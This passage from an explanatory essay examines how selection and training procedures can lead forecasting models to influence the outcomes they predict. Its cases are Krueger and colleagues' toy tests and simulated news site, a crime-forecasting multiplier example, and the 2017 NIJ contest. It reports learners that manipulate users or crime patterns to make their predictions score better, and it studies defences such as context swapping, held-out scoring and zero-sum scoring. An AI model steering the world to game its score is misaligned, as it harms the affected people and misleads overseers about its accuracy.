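Even when the incentive is hidden, the forecaster still changes crime through patrols, and some of those changes may happen to improve its score. Influence is not always bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision warning that makes its own prediction false because the driver avoids the crash. They are concerned that changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the score stays the same.

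### Two small tests

Krueger and colleagues built two tests to find out when this happens, both simple enough that any revealed incentive would show up in behavior.

In the first test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the variance of the first drops to zero in the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on the second number and removes all of the error on the first. If both variances are normally 1, the total error falls from 2 to about 1.25.

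Plain gradient descent passed this test. It adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error, which pulls the second prediction back to zero. That calculation doesn't include the benefit of a higher prediction, which comes one step later.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a model in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best-scoring 20% and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Models that happened to predict more than 0.5 now had lower errors, so the method copied them. With large populations, the models often failed the test, although each copy still learned by plain gradient descent.

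The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a point. A program that always cooperates earns 0 per step, while one that always defects earns −½. The researchers set the program to count only its immediate reward, so it should defect. It did so under ordinary training, but often cooperated under population-based training. This failure was more common with larger populations, which contain more unusual learners, and with shorter intervals between rounds of selection, which make selection more frequent.

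One explanation is that the outer loop covers a longer period than the inner one. When the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over several steps, the program again learned to cooperate, but it did not when the period was only one step.

But population-based training caused cooperation even when it selected after every step, probably because a program's current move predicts its previous one well. A program that switches from cooperating to defecting earns ½ point once and then −½ point in every later step, which is less than steady cooperators earn, so selection tends to remove it.

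The same correlation can cause failures without any outer loop. Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning, keeps an average reward for each action. Because the program usually repeats its last move, most of its data on each action come from steps that followed the same action. This makes cooperating look better than it is for a program that counts only immediate rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, Q-learning settled on mostly cooperating, and some failures persisted in runs of 50,000 steps. This happened only under favorable starting conditions, including one artificial memory of a bad outcome from defecting; without them, the program always learned to defect.

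### A simulated news site

The third experiment was closer to a real product. A small neural network recommended articles to ten types of users and tried to predict which article each would click on. Showing an article made that type of user more interested in its topic. How much users liked the top article also affected how likely they were to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by predicting better, by changing what users liked, or by losing the users who were hard to predict.

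Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, each with 20 copies of the network. Selecting for accuracy made the networks accurate sooner. It also made the mix of users change faster, and users' interests change faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

More accurate networks might simply have had more influence, so the researchers also compared networks with the same accuracy. The networks trained with selection changed users more than the others did when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was below. This suggests that only fairly strong predictors could benefit from their influence. The researchers had built the influence into the simulation, and the results held only for some settings, such as when the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests. The experiment shows that selection can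 increase an existing influence, but not how large the effect would be on a real site.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up accuracy now to make its environment more predictable, the next learner gets the benefit. In the two small tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level seen without selection, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection at every step. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation. On the news site, however, swapping did not noticeably reduce the changes in users, because the copies of the site had become different and networks no longer suited the copies they were moved to.

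### Outer loops in policing

An outer loop for crime forecasts could simply choose one number. Suppose a vendor's software refits as usual, then multiplies the fitted crime rate by a setting m, perhaps to correct for underreporting. The vendor tries a different value of m in each of four groups of cities, all made of cells like the deterrence cell. In each group, refitting settles where θ = m(b + κθ), which gives θ = mb/(1 − mκ).

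| Multiplier m | Forecast | Crime rate | Squared error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 0.130 |
| 1.25 | 18.2% | 14.5% | 0.126 |
| 1.5 | 20.7% | 13.8% | 0.124 |
| 2 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 0.125 |

The vendor keeps the multiplier of 1.5, which brings the forecast close to the optimum of 21.9%. Nobody measured κ or tried to influence crime. If the vendor had tested the four multipliers on any single set of past records, it would have chosen 1, because the fitted average has the lowest error on those records.

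Where patrols mainly discover incidents, the same procedure can select a multiplier below 1. With b = 0.1 and κ = 0.3, the error is 0.107 for a multiplier of 0.5 and 0.122 for a multiplier of 1, so the vendor would keep the version that sends fewer officers.

Such comparisons could take several forms in policing:

| Outer loop | What it compares | Period | Can earlier forecasts influence the score? |
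|---|---|---|---|
| A vendor keeps the settings with the best field hit rate | Versions in different cities, or in one city at different times | Months | Yes, if each version's hit rate comes from records made while patrols followed it |
| A department renews contracts on accuracy | The current product with a target or with an earlier product | A year or more | Yes, because patrols followed the product for the whole period |
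| Software tunes itself on live results | Settings that it tries one after another | Days or weeks | Yes, although slow effects may count towards the next setting's score |
| Reinforcement learning assigns patrols | Patrol assignments, by the reward that follows | One shift or longer | Yes, and this is usually the purpose |

Whether model selection optimizes influence depends mainly on whether each candidate is scored on records that its own use influenced. If a department tests a rival product on records made under the current one, the rival's score doesn't reflect what its own patrols would have changed. The current product may even have an advantage, as in the earlier hit-rate example, where whichever cell was flagged had more recorded crime. But a vendor that compared the field hit rates of the two maps in that example would choose the map whose patrols added more records.

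Reinforcement learning for patrols differs from the other cases because its designers want it to affect crime. Rewarding the program for each reported crime avoided encourages it to deter crime, while rewarding it for each correct forecast encourages it to make crime predictable. Limiting the reward to a single shift would not remove the incentive to make crime predictable, since a patrol can affect crime during that shift. The Q-learning result suggests that longer-lasting effects could also create this incentive, because if the program rarely changes its assignments, each assignment's average reward includes the lasting effects of earlier patrols in the same places.

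Selection in policing would probably be slow. By the sample-size calculation used earlier for patrol trials, distinguishing multipliers of 1 and 1.5 in the deterrence cell takes about 19,000 cell-weeks for each multiplier. With crime in about 1% of shifts (b = 0.012, κ = −0.4), it takes about 110,000 cell-shifts for each. A city that flags 240 cells once a day would need 15 months per multiplier. A vendor with dozens of customers could collect the data much faster. An outer loop also doesn't need statistical significance, because a small average advantage can add up over many rounds. But a department that reviews its contract every few years makes only a few comparisons a decade.

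None of the studies of crime forecasters discussed so far reports a deployed product that selects models this way, though none was designed to look for one. PredPol's published fitting procedure has no such step.

### The 2017 forecasting challenge

One documented outer loop in crime forecasting comes from a contest run by the National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department. The institute offered up to $1.2 million in prizes for forecasts of calls to the police in Portland, Oregon. Contestants received five years of records and had to submit forecasts by February 28, 2017. The institute then compared the forecasts with calls made between March 1 and May 31. The contest had four categories of calls and five forecast periods, from one week to three months.

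Each entry divided the city into equal cells and flagged cells covering 0.25 to 0.75 square miles in total. The institute scored entries on the predictive accuracy index (PAI), which is the hit rate divided by the flagged share of the city, and the prediction efficiency index, both described earlier.

In *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts*, Mohler and Porter (2017) describe an entry that won 9 of the 20 PAI categories among large businesses. (Mohler listed PredPol as an affiliation.) Their inner loop fitted a model on a given grid and calculated its PAI on held-out records. Their outer loop changed the shape, angle and position of the grid cells to raise that score. Optimizing the grid instead of keeping it fixed raised one model's PAI from 13.6 to 18.1 for burglary and from 78.8 to 85.0 for street crime.

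This outer loop could not optimize influence, because it used data from spring 2016 and earlier, which the new grids could not affect. The contest also fixed every forecast before the first scored call. An entry could have changed the calls only if the police had acted on it, and the published rules contain nothing about whether the police saw the entries.

A small change would turn the same method into a search for influence. If a department used each grid to direct patrols for a month and gave the optimizer the resulting PAI, the code could stay the same. The street crime category included vice calls and shots fired, and Jabri found that calls about shots fired rose when PredPol flagged a cell. Grids that sent officers to places with many such incidents could score a higher PAI because of the calls their patrols added.

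The contest also shows how noisy selection can be. In the first week, one of Mohler and Porter's models had a PAI of 29.5 for burglary because one of the city's 20 burglaries fell in its flagged cells, and a second would have doubled the score.

### Who is doing the optimizing

In the multiplier example, the software calculates an average and multiplies it by 1.5, which is nothing like an agent manipulating crime. PredPol's own formula has no term for police, so it cannot represent that a higher forecast may bring more patrols. On this reading, it is misleading to say the forecaster has an incentive to influence anything.

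On the other reading, the vendor, the departments and the software form one system. That system tried four multipliers, recorded the results, and kept the one whose effects on crime made its forecasts score best. An agent that wanted crime to be predictable would have made the same choice. Krueger and colleagues make the general point that a performance measure specifies only the goal, while the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the system reaches it.

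Both readings are correct about the example, but they suggest different checks. Someone who audits only the code will find a harmless multiplier. To find the selection for influence, an auditor also has to ask how the vendor chose the multiplier.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) suggests treating it as a sign of intention when a system reliably produces an outcome that behavior without an aim would almost never reach. A single high multiplier would not meet this standard, since a vendor could easily pick it for another reason. It would be more telling if a forecaster overstated crime where patrols deter it and understated recorded crime where patrols discover it. Optimal forecasts have this pattern when crime is rare, and ordinary errors have no obvious reason to follow it.

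### Selecting on data the model did not influence

Bengio and colleagues propose an AI system that only makes predictions, and their training rules address outer loops. They warn that choosing between saved versions of a model by their error after deployment would create pressure to steer the world. Their design therefore allows developers to select versions only by their performance on a fixed dataset. Outcomes that follow from a prediction may enter the data for a later training run, but developers cannot use them to select a version from the current run.

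A crime forecasting vendor could adopt the same rule, and Mohler and Porter's tuning on past data already follows it. Under the rule, ordinary refitting would still train the model on data that patrols had changed. The vendor also couldn't favor a version for reducing crime unless it measured that reduction separately.

The wider safety argument by Bengio and colleagues applies less well here. They argue that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor by accident because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In the multiplier example, one wrong number is enough to cause harm, and the vendor finds it by trying four values.

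A second safeguard is to score the software only where officers do not receive its forecasts. A department could withhold the forecasts for a random set of cells each week. In the deterrence cell, the crime rate without extra patrols is 20% whatever the software predicts, so a version cannot improve its score by attracting patrols. Scoring this way also rewards forecasts of the crime that would happen without patrols. However, some high-risk cells would go without directed patrols. The method also fails if nearby patrols affect the withheld cells, or if deterrence from earlier weeks has not worn off.

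Context swapping would mean rotating software versions between districts, which could remove the advantage a version gets from effects that appear after it has moved on. But patrols also deter and detect crime while they are present, so each version would still get credit for much of its own influence. Districts also differ, as the copies of the news site did.

### Changing how forecasts are scored

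A forecaster could instead predict two crime rates for each cell, one with a patrol and one without. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proves that such forecasts have a single correct answer if the condition accounts for the forecast's whole effect on the outcome. In the earlier cut-off cell, where patrols reduce crime from 20% to 10% of weeks, forecasts of 10% with patrols and 20% without remain correct whatever the department does. A single forecast would keep switching between 10% and 20%. This works only if the forecast affects crime through patrols alone, so it would fail if officers became more vigilant because the software flagged a cell.

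Ordinary scores can still reward influence over whether patrols occur. In the same cell, an accurate forecast has a squared error of 0.09 with patrols and 0.16 without, so an outer loop would favor versions that attract patrols. Scoring only miscalibration, as described earlier, removes this advantage.

Performative stability does not settle which forecast to use when several would be accurate. The problem Heitzig raises for a single forecaster also applies to selection. If copies of the software settle on different stable forecasts, an outer loop that selects by ordinary squared error will keep the forecast whose outcomes are more predictable. Bengio and colleagues would leave such choices to separate code with explicit criteria that people can audit. For a police department, those criteria could be a written patrol policy.

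*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) develops a different approach for decisions based on forecasts. At least two forecasters predict the result of each possible action, and each receives its own score minus the average score of the others. If one forecaster makes the result easier to predict, the others benefit equally, so it gains nothing.

In the earlier example, two patrol plans give a 50% and a 25% chance of a week without serious crime. A single forecaster could lower its expected error by reporting 20% for the better plan, so that the department chose the worse one. Now suppose the department has two forecasters and adopts the plan with the highest number from either. If one reports 20% for the better plan and the other honestly reports 50%, the department still adopts the better plan. Their expected squared errors are 0.34 and 0.25, so the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09. If both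 lie, either can gain by switching to the truth.

Hudson proves that this arrangement leads to honest forecasts and the best action, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. In simulations with eight actions and eight outcomes, a model trained without the rule became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate across all actions, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With zero-sum training, both accuracy and results continued to improve, and the training also reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. These were toy simulations, and Hudson suggests tests on real data as a next step.

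Zero-sum scoring also works in the single-cell model, even without separate forecasts for each action. Suppose patrols follow the average of two forecasts, and each forecaster's score is its rival's squared error minus its own. The unpredictability of crime is the same for both and cancels out. Against a rival that gives the stable forecast θ_S, a forecast of θ has an expected score of

−(1 − κ)(θ − θ_S)²

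If κ is below 1, the best reply is therefore the stable forecast too. In the deterrence cell, the optimal forecast of 0.219 would lose to the stable one by about 0.005. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly find that prediction market prices end up close to a stable forecast if no single trader has much weight.

Joint scoring cannot correct the records. If patrols double the number of recorded incidents in a cell without changing crime, both forecasters score best by predicting the doubled number.
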